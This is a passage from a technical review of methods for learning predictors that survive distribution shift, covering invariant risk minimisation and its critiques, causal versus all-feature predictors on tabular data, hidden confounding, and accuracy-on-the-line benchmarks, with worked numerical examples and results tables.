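The problem has two levels because checking the condition for a single Φ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment. For squared error or cross-entropy, the condition requires the average label given the features, E[Y | Φ(X)], to be the same in every environment. A representation that kept the background would fail the condition, because grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in one country than in the other.

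The exact problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so the practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. If f is the whole predictor, training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · f) in w, at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a single number that multiplies all of f's outputs, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero if the outputs have the best scale for environment e. If stretching the outputs would lower the loss in one environment and shrinking them would lower it in another, f depends on something whose strength varies between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that when w is linear, checking this one number is as good as checking a full set of weights.

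### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with added colour. They gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so that even a model that recognised every digit would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the final label for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. In training, colour therefore predicted the label better than shape did.

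A simplified version shows how the penalty works. The label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best predictor that uses only colour is 0.7 × colour. Its outputs are too small in the environment with 90% agreement, where the best multiplier for them is 1.14, and too large in the other, where it is 0.86. The best predictor that uses only shape is 0.5 × shape, and the best multiplier for its outputs is 1 in both environments.

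| | loss, summed over both environments | penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | 0.51 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.75 | 0 |

The shape predictor has the lower total only if λ is above about 25, so with λ = 10 the colour predictor's total would still be lower.

For the real images, Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

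| | training environments | test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test environment. The greyscale model did better still, but people would remove colour only if they already distrusted it as a predictor.

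The comparison favoured IRM in how the training settings were chosen. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original experimenters chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings for both methods and squared error as the loss. IRM still generally had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the IRM network that did best on the training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs 0.

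### How many environments are enough?

Two environments were enough to identify the colour as unstable because it was the only unstable feature. When several features are unstable, some combination of them may look stable by accident. Suppose two laboratory readings each depend on a disease, but the instruments differ between hospitals. The table gives the average readings of ill patients. Healthy patients have the same averages with the opposite sign, and each reading has independent normal noise with variance 1.

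| | reading 1 | reading 2 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| hospital A (training) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| hospital B (training) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| hospital C (deployment) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each reading is unstable, but their sum has exactly the same relation to the disease at A and B. Suppose there is also a feature that is stable at every hospital, with an average of 1 in ill patients and the same noise. A predictor that uses only this feature is right 84% of the time at every hospital. A predictor that also uses the sum of the readings meets IRM's condition too. It is right 99% of the time at A and B, so it has the lower training risk and IRM selects it, but it is right only 20% of the time at hospital C. If C had been a third training hospital, no combination of the two readings would have looked stable.

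In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove this in general for data that are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features with normal noise. Under mild conditions, the solution to IRM's exact problem is the best stable predictor if and only if the training environments outnumber the unstable features. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can meet IRM's condition and make fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. Photographs may contain thousands of unstable features, but few data sets have more than a handful of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that their own guarantee also required many environments, but hoped two would often be enough in practice.

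When the data are a nonlinear mixture, more environments may not help unless they cover nearly every setting the predictor will meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that gives the stable predictor's answer when the unstable features are close to values typical of a training environment, and ERM's answer otherwise. With 1,000 unstable features, they can define "close" so that fewer than one training input in a trillion falls outside this range. The penalty is then almost zero, and no realistic data set would contain an example on which the two predictors differ. In a new environment far from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the range, so the constructed predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable features' relation to the label reverses strongly enough, this predictor is wrong about 97% of the time.

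This theorem shows that an unstable predictor can score very well on the penalised objective. It doesn't show that training would find that predictor, and training on the coloured digits evidently didn't. But it removes the guarantee in the case IRM was designed for, where the deployment environment is very different from the training environments.

### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which arises when the penalty replaces the exact condition. They used the simplified coloured digits, but with shape agreeing with the label 90% of the time, and colour agreeing 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The exact version of IRM gives 0.8 × shape, as intended. The practical version with a very large λ gives a predictor that uses both shape and colour. The table shows its outputs for images with shape +1. The outputs for shape −1 are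 the same with the signs and colours reversed.

| | output | average label, first environment | average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

In both environments, the output is too high when shape and colour agree and too low when they disagree. Stretching all the outputs would reduce the errors in the second row and increase those in the first. These effects cancel exactly within each environment, so the penalty is zero. The exact condition rules this predictor out, because it allows a classifier to change each output separately, and the best changes differ between the environments.

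The next table gives the loss of each predictor, again as half the squared error. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| | first training environment | second training environment | test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| practical IRM, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version did worse at test than ERM, and Kamath and colleagues prove that adding any number of training environments would not change the result as long as colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each. It fails only in its confidence, since all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these agreement rates, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

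Random variation in the sample can also make IRM fail. In another example with three environments, both versions of IRM found the stable predictor when given the exact probabilities. Kamath and colleagues then changed the agreement rates by up to half a percentage point, as sampling might. With a very large λ, the practical version then always output 0, because no useful predictor had exactly the same relation to the label in all three environments. A modeller therefore needs a λ large enough to discourage unstable predictors but small enough to allow useful ones, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

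Even the exact version of IRM can pick the wrong one of two stable predictors. Suppose two tests can each come back positive, negative or inconclusive. Each test alone has the same relation to the disease at every hospital, but their joint relation to it varies, so a stable predictor can use only one of them. If the second test is rarely inconclusive at the training hospitals, IRM selects it. At a new hospital where that test is usually inconclusive, the first test would have predicted the disease better.

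### When the base rate changes too

In all these examples, the base rate of the label was the same in every environment. In anti-causal prediction, a change in the base rate can make IRM's condition impossible to meet. The clinical sign described earlier meant a 90% chance of disease in the case-control study but only 8.3% at the clinic. If these were two training environments, no classifier that used the sign would be best in both. A classifier that ignored the sign would also fail, because the best constant prediction is 0.50 in the study and 0.01 at the clinic. IRM therefore treats the sign as unreliable, even though the disease produces it at the same rate in both environments.

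Grunenwald and colleagues make this argument and then test IRM on the text data from their 2026 experiments, in which ordinary training failed on three kinds of spurious correlation. The task is anti-causal, because a film's genre causes the words in its description. They kept the classes equally common in every environment, so the experiments show how IRM performs on this task when base rates are fixed, but not when they change. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test data, first for ERM and then for IRM.

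| source of the association | helpful book reviews (causal) | news topics (causal) | thriller or romance (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstable effect of the label | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| common cause | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

IRM did better in all nine cases but lost 2 to 12 percentage points on data like the training data. It raised average accuracy on the reversed gender–profession data from 43% to 79%, and accuracy improved for every pair of professions. The advantage grew as the two training environments became more different. If they were identical, there was nothing to compare, and IRM reduced to ERM.

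These results are probably close to the best IRM can do. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer, which avoids the nonlinear problem that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. They also chose λ using accuracy on reversed test data, which a modeller wouldn't have. In that search, ERM was more accurate than IRM at every λ in all 12 comparisons that involved a common cause, so the gains in the table's middle row depend on the settings.

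IRM was less successful with a shortcut whose meaning the language model had already learned. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly into favourable reviews and the other mostly into unfavourable ones. With a penalty of λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with the misleading name rose from 57% to 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. A weaker penalty of λ = 10 raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, but left the predictor much more sensitive to the names than the stronger penalty did.

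### What has to stay the same?

When base rates differ between environments, training can penalise differences in P(Φ(X) | Y), the distribution of the features within each label, instead of requiring the same P(Y | Φ(X)) in every environment. The clinical sign is not penalised, because its distribution within each label is the same at any prevalence. The modeller can then use the earlier correction to adjust the predictions to each base rate.

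But matching features within each label fails when a feature causes the label. Suppose 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get a disease, and the share of smokers is 50% in one region and 10% in another. Smoking status predicts the same risk of disease in both regions, but 91% of the ill people smoke in the first region and 53% in the second, so the penalty would discourage using smoking as a predictor. A third kind of method requires the features to have the same overall distribution across environments. It would discourage using either smoking or the sign.

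| what the method requires to be the same | smoking (cause), when the share of smokers changes | clinical sign (effect), when the prevalence changes |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y given the feature), as in IRM | same | different |
| P(feature given Y) | different | same |
| P(feature) | different | different |

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out which requirement suits which causal graph. They assume that some unrecorded factor Z affects the input but not the label, that Z and the label share a hidden cause, and that only the distribution of this hidden cause changes between environments. They then prove that the graph must belong to one of three families. In each, a different distribution involving the stable part of the input, which Z does not affect, stays the same:

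- In the anti-causal family, the label causes the stable part, and P(stable part | Y) stays the same. Their example is a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, used in 11 clinics in Thailand. Damaged blood vessels look the same everywhere, but the lighting in the room varies, and staff may leave the light on more often for patients with poor sight.
- In the confounded-outcome family, the stable part causes the label, and P(stable part) stays the same. Readers judge a review by its content, but cheerful people may both write cheerful reviews and be more likely to find reviews helpful. The share of cheerful people differs between books and electronics.
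- In the confounded-descendant family, the input contains causes and effects of the label, and the hidden cause may affect any part except the label's direct causes. P(Y | stable part) stays the same, and the stable part is exactly those direct causes. A disease predicted from a large set of medical tests can have this structure.

IRM's condition therefore suits the last family, but in the other two it may penalise features that a modeller wants to keep. This agrees with the earlier proof by Kaur and colleagues that no single independence condition is right for every way a spurious correlation can arise.

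In principle, one method works for all three families. If the modeller can alter each training input in all the ways that Z could, and in no others, then requiring the predictor to give the same answer for every version of an input produces the best predictor that ignores Z. For the retina photographs, this would mean brightening and darkening each picture. But the modeller has to know what varies, and an alteration that seems harmless can change the correct label, as when altering the colours in a photograph of a bird may make it a picture of another species.

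### Learning the stable and unstable parts together

For anti-causal data, Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, developed a method that doesn't require the modeller to record or even name Z. It gives each environment its own predictor,

f_e(X) = g(X) + M_e · h(X)

The function g should capture the stable part of the input and is the same in every environment. The function h should capture the unstable part, and the weights M_e can change between environments. If neither part affects the other, the causal graph implies that g(X) and h(X) are independent among examples with the same label, so training penalises any correlation between them within each label. The method can still fail to separate the two parts, because independence is necessary but not sufficient for a correct split, and the penalty applies only to correlation.

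The method yields two predictors. The modeller can use g alone in a new environment, or fit new weights using a few labelled examples from that environment. The table gives accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

| | no labels from the new environment | after training on 10 labelled examples |
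|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Jiang and Veitch's method | 70.3% | 85.3% |

A predictor that ignores colour can't exceed 75% accuracy. The new method passed this limit after ten examples because it had kept colour in h and could reverse colour's weight. IRM had discarded most of the colour information, so the extra examples made no difference.

Jiang and Veitch also tested their method on natural data. On Camelyon17, which involves detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital not used in training, its accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 71.6% for IRM and 70.8% for ERM. On PACS, which contains pictures in four styles, they trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Their method was 1 to 3 points more accurate than ERM on paintings, cartoons and photographs, but 3 points less accurate on sketches. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the training styles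 were too similar in that case, because all three contained colour and the sketches did not. They also resampled PACS so that every class was equally common in each style. Without this step, the best stable predictor can differ between environments, though they argue that removing the unstable part should still help.

### Comparing errors instead of features

Other methods compare only how well a predictor does in each environment. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group of examples where the model currently does worst. Whether this helps depends on how the modeller defines the groups. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, group DRO favours a rule that uses colour, which is right 80% of the time in its worse group, over one that uses shape, which is right 75% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that minimising the worst environment's loss amounts to ERM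 with some weighting of the environments. Colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so it remains more useful than shape under any weighting.

The result changes if the modeller makes a separate group for every combination of label and colour. The colour rule is then always wrong in two of the four groups, while the shape rule is right 75% of the time in every group. Group DRO therefore needs no causal graph, but someone has to know which feature is spurious and label each training example with its value.

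Risk extrapolation penalises the variance of the losses across environments. This works on Colored MNIST because the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20%, while the shape rule has 25% in both environments. The method relies on the stable predictor being equally accurate everywhere, which fails if the label is noisier in some environments. An example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to argue for IRM shows the problem. It has the same equations as the earlier example of toxin exposure (X₁), illness (Y) and laboratory reading (X₂), with k = 1. The variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The causal predictor X₁ has mean squared errors of 10 and 20. ERM's predictor, which relies almost entirely on X₂, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. These are lower and closer together, so a penalty on the variance of the losses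 would favour the unstable predictor. IRM's penalty distinguishes the two predictors here, because it is zero for X₁ and positive for ERM's predictor. The earlier objections also apply to risk extrapolation, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to it and to several other variants of IRM.

### Does comparing environments beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods of this kind. Earlier papers had used different data sets, networks and rules for choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. DomainBed included seven image data sets with several environments each, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best performance on all the data sets. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM and similar methods also showed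 no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes text as well as images. Wang and Veitch wrote in 2022 that each method improved robustness in some situations but none consistently beat ERM.

Choosing a method's settings is part of the difficulty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. For example, in Colored MNIST, the colour rule is right 85% of the time on held-out data from the two training environments and the shape rule 75%, so anyone who chooses by accuracy on that data will choose settings that favour colour. Setting aside one whole environment for the choice doesn't help, because colour is still right at least 80% of the time there and IRM is left with only one environment to train on.

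The benchmarks may also leave little for these methods to improve on. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label photographs by looking at them, P(Y | X) is nearly the same in every environment, so ERM should do well with enough data. They expect comparing environments to be more useful when the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

How well IRM works also depends on the choice of environments. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov on sentence pairs from MNLI, the data set in which negation predicts contradiction. IRM brought little benefit when the environments were genres, such as fiction or telephone conversations. It did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. But a modeller who can build such environments already knows the bias,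 and could balance the data or use Group DRO instead. IRM would be most useful for biases that nobody has identified, but the evidence that it works is weakest for those.

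## Do predictors built on causes do better on real data?

On tabular data about people, predictors that use only causes of the label have mostly done worse than predictors that use every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared the two on 16 tasks and found no case where the causal predictor did better in a new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found that carefully implemented ERM matched the specialised methods on images, but a method like IRM can fail because it doesn't find the stable features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves.

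### Sorting the features by hand

Most of the tasks are yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether someone is unemployed or voted in a presidential election. The data come from surveys, hospital records and an online learning program, and 14 of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Nastl and Hardt used published research and the advice of a medical practitioner to sort the features into overlapping groups:

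- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that may be both causes and effects of the label, and features that plausibly affect it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. Four of the 25 features count as causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure and health insurance, which people with diabetes have a reason to get because treatment is expensive.

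The table shows how many features each group contains in five other tasks.

| task | new environment | all | arguably causal | causal | anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| unemployment | people without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| voting | the South | 54 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| high blood pressure | overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
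| death in hospital | patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed to resist distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

### All features did at least as well

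In all 16 tasks, predictors that used every feature matched or beat the causal predictors, within the margin of error, in both the training environments and the new one. Predictors that used the arguably causal features also matched or beat those that used the smaller causal set in all 16.

In seven of the 16 tasks, predictors that used all the features lost significantly less accuracy than causal predictors when moved to a new environment. This matters because a causal predictor that lost less accuracy might still be useful, even if it was less accurate everywhere. The causal predictor lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where it gave everyone the more common label. In seven of the tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the more common label.

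When one label is much more common than the other, very different predictors can have similar accuracy. In the diabetes task, all the predictors are within about a percentage point of each other, including one that always predicts "no diabetes". In the income task, accuracies range from roughly 60% to 80% in New England. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

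More surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them. Predictors that used only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

For example, suppose 20% of people are at high risk of a disease, and 40% of this high-risk group have it, compared with 5% of everyone else. A symptom appears in 60% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it.

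| per 1,000 people | ill, with the symptom | healthy, with the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| high risk | 48 | 36 |
| everyone else | 24 | 228 |

Someone at high risk has a 40% chance of being ill, and someone with the symptom has a 21% chance. The most accurate predictor that uses either feature alone therefore classifies everyone as healthy and is right 88% of the time. But 57% of high-risk people with the symptom are ill, so a predictor that uses both features classifies them as ill and is right 89.2% of the time. If the symptom becomes more common among healthy people, this predictor remains more accurate until 40% of them have it. Similarly, in the earlier linear example, the unstable laboratory reading was still worth keeping after its link to the illness had weakened by 60%.

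### Letting an algorithm choose

Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and their accuracy typically fell between that of these models and that of models trained on the causal features. The methods may have found similar features, or they may just have been weak predictors.

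Algorithms that try to discover causes from data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in one of six tasks. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences between variables, returned at least one in four of 14 tasks, and a version that allows for hidden causes did so in one of 14. PC returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

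Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand and could have made mistakes, so they trained another 468,000 models to check the results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set and tried 500 random subsets of the features in every task. Almost no subset clearly beat the full set in the new environment. The exceptions all came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning program. Leaving out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy.

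Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result. It doesn't support causal predictors, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. The skill's effect may differ between groups of students. If the new students had been taught rounding well and fractions badly, the old relation between skill and answer would mislead a predictor. The mechanism that produces the label would then have changed, which the theory assumes does not happen.

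### How far does this count against the theory?

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, but they question how often its assumptions hold. The causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error if the other variables can change without limit, but Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy on each task after one particular change. In their simulations, the causal features gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

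The theory also requires the modeller to have all the direct causes, or at least those whose distribution may change. The causal sets in this study were too small for that. For income, the four causal features were age, gender, race and place of birth. Education and occupation were classed as only arguably causal, because people need money to study and their other income may affect which job they choose. Without occupation, a predictor of income lacks one of the most important causes. The arguably causal sets were meant to include every recorded cause, but they probably contain some effects too. The study therefore shows that a short list of undisputed causes is a poor basis for prediction, but it provides less evidence about a complete list.

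Even a complete list of causes would not be enough if their effects varied from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect this. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they had much less effect in California.

They also suggest why using all the features might work. If the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is (covariate shift), the most accurate predictor in one environment is also the most accurate in the others. A flexible model with enough data will come close to that predictor whether or not the features are causes.

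### Hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, hidden confounding shift. This is a change in the distribution of an unrecorded variable U that affects both the features X and the label Y. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. If U changes, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change at once. Only the joint distribution of X and Y given the unrecorded U stays the same.

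The following example is a small version of one of their simulations:

X := −U + noise, Y := X + 2U + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1, and U is −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 for every unit of X. But the environment with the higher U has lower X and higher Y, so a regression on the pooled data gives a slope of −0.6, an example of Simpson's paradox. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, IRM, risk extrapolation and Group DRO also learned a slope with the wrong sign.

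We now add a proxy W := U + noise, where the noise again has variance 1. W does not affect Y, but it carries information about U. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors in a new environment.

| U at deployment | causal effect of X only (slope 1) | pooled regression on X | pooled regression on X and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.56 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 17.00 | 4.20 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 65.00 | 6.12 | 3.37 |

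The predictor with the correct causal slope is best when U is 0, its training average, and by far the worst when U is 2 or 4. Adding the proxy helps in every row. If nothing else shifts X, the average of X in each environment is an even better proxy, because here it equals −U. A predictor that used this average would have an error of 1 in every row. This is why Reddy and colleagues recommend learning how the relation differs between environments, instead of looking only for what stays the same.

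Proxies could therefore explain why Nastl and Hardt's extra features helped. To look into this, Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on eight of the TableShift tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table gives average accuracy in the new environments.

| | causal | arguably causal | all |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
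| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, nearly all of the gain comes from adding features that may well be causes. The remaining features add only 0.3 points, and they slightly reduce accuracy for three of the five methods. These results are at least as consistent with important causes missing from the causal sets as with non-causes acting as proxies.

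The direct evidence for hidden confounding is weak. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much each distribution varied between environments and found all four kinds of change in all eight tasks. But other processes can produce the same pattern. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, which change the mechanism for the label without any hidden common cause. Some of the estimates also can't be right. Reddy and colleagues measured the change in P(Y | X) by mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another. Mutual information with a two-valued label can't exceed 1 bit, but their estimates are about 2 for seven of the eight tasks.

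Their main theorem also has a problem. It states that, under hidden confounding, the information a prediction carries about the label depends only on the information the features contain about it within each environment, minus the part the prediction doesn't use. But suppose the hidden confounder U almost completely determines both the features X and the label Y, and is constant within each environment. X then gives almost no information about Y within an environment, but predicts it very well across environments. The proof relies on two inequalities that the causal graph doesn't guarantee, and one of them fails in this case. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version still includes the claim that generalisation requires learning relationships specific to each environment. The simpler point, that proxies help when a hidden cause shifts, doesn't depend on the theorem.

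### Accuracy on the line

Another observation seems to count against the theory. When many models are trained on the same data, those that are more accurate in training conditions are usually more accurate in a new environment too. Miller and colleagues (2021) named this pattern accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They first replace each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy on the line means that the models' rescaled pairs of accuracies, one from each environment, lie close to a straight line.

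Relying on a spurious feature should produce the opposite pattern, because it raises accuracy in training and lowers it elsewhere. In the earlier example with two noisy features, the model that used both was more accurate in training than the model that used only the stable one, but less accurate once the spurious correlation reversed. If real shifts were often like this, the models that were most accurate in training would often be the least accurate in deployment. Many researchers have concluded from accuracy on the line that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

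Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states one such condition. The association between the label and the non-causal features must reverse in the new environment, or its signal must become much weaker relative to the noise.

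The example with two features shows why a small change isn't enough. Suppose the spurious feature equals the label times a strength, plus the same noise as before, and the strength is 1 in training.

| strength at deployment | uses both features | uses the stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| −1 | 74.9% | 84.1% |

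The model that relies on the spurious feature outperforms the other until the feature has lost more than half its strength. On a benchmark with a milder shift, it would still score higher, as it does on the training data, so the results couldn't show which model depends on an unstable association.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined widely used benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, they examined image data sets from DomainBed and WILDS and a large collection of online comments. The researchers list the few data sets that meet their conditions and recommend using natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more.

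This is a good reason not to use most existing benchmarks to compare methods for resisting spurious correlations, but it doesn't show how often modellers need such methods. If researchers discard every data set on which ERM does well, the remaining ones can't show how common harmful shifts are. The environments in these benchmarks are mostly real hospitals, places and collections of images, so ERM's usual success on them is still evidence about the shifts that modellers meet. When accuracy on the line is absent, a spurious correlation isn't necessarily the cause, since Sanyal and colleagues found that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also reverse the pattern.

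### Failures hidden in an average

An average over a whole test set can also hide a harmful shift that affects only some of the cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
2. Record which examples from the new environment each model classifies correctly.
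3. Search for a subset of those examples, of a chosen size, on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

Their most striking result comes from 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect any abnormality, then tested on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between the models' accuracy in training conditions and their accuracy on the new collection was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 images it was −0.60. Models that were more accurate in training conditions did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which contains the heart). A change in the base rate can't explain the result, because 39% of images in the subset showed no abnormality,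 compared with 38% in the whole collection.

A pattern that holds on most of the images can reverse on the whole collection. Suppose model A is right on 68% of the subset, which makes up 77% of the images, and on 90% of the rest, while model B is right on 70% of the subset and 60% of the rest. Model B is better on the subset, but model A is better overall, by 73% to 68%.

The table gives the largest subset they found in each data set with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

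| data set | test examples | largest such subset |
|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| tumours in tissue, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| tumours in tissue, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| wild animals in camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| objects drawn in different styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

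The selected camera-trap images include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The images left out tend to show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight, as in the training data.

The search looks for negative correlations, so finding some is unsurprising. In further checks, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation stayed negative for new models, even ones from different families of neural networks. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. Selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than chance would predict. The selected images therefore have something in common that affects many different models in the same way.

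These checks use new models but the same images. They don't show that a new set of X-rays would contain as large a subset, or that spurious features are the cause. The 77% is the share of images that the search could include while keeping the correlation negative, and the number of patients for whom a better model is worse could be much smaller. Suppose the better models do worse on only 5,500 of the 55,000 images and all models do equally well on the rest. The correlation over the whole subset would still be strongly negative, because images on which the models don't differ have little effect on it. Running the same search on held-out images from the training collections would show how large a subset it finds when nothing has shifted.

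Wrong labels are another possible explanation, since a better model will disagree with a wrong label more often. But if they were the main cause, vision-language models that had not been trained for the task should have shown the negative pattern too. Instead, their accuracy on the training collections and their accuracy on the selected X-rays had a positive correlation of 0.94. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that such models are robust, because both sets of X-rays may have been new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

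Researchers have shown that accuracy on the line can coexist with failures on particular groups of cases, but not how often this happens. One version of the paper describes the pattern as often an artifact of averaging over different kinds of example, while the abstract in the conference proceedings says only that it can be one.

### Choosing with a few labelled examples

A modeller with some labelled examples from the new environment doesn't have to decide in advance between causal features and all features. Kostin and colleagues consider a modeller who draws up a list of candidate feature sets that might be stable, fits a linear predictor to each on the training data and uses n labelled deployment examples to choose. As explained earlier, the number of labels this takes depends on the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. With n labels and at least one good candidate,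 the gap has to be more than about

log(number of candidates) / n

The proof that a much smaller gap is not enough covers only two candidates. When n is small compared with 1/gap, for any method there are cases where, with a fixed probability, its error exceeds the optimum by at least one eighth of the gap. The proof leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists.

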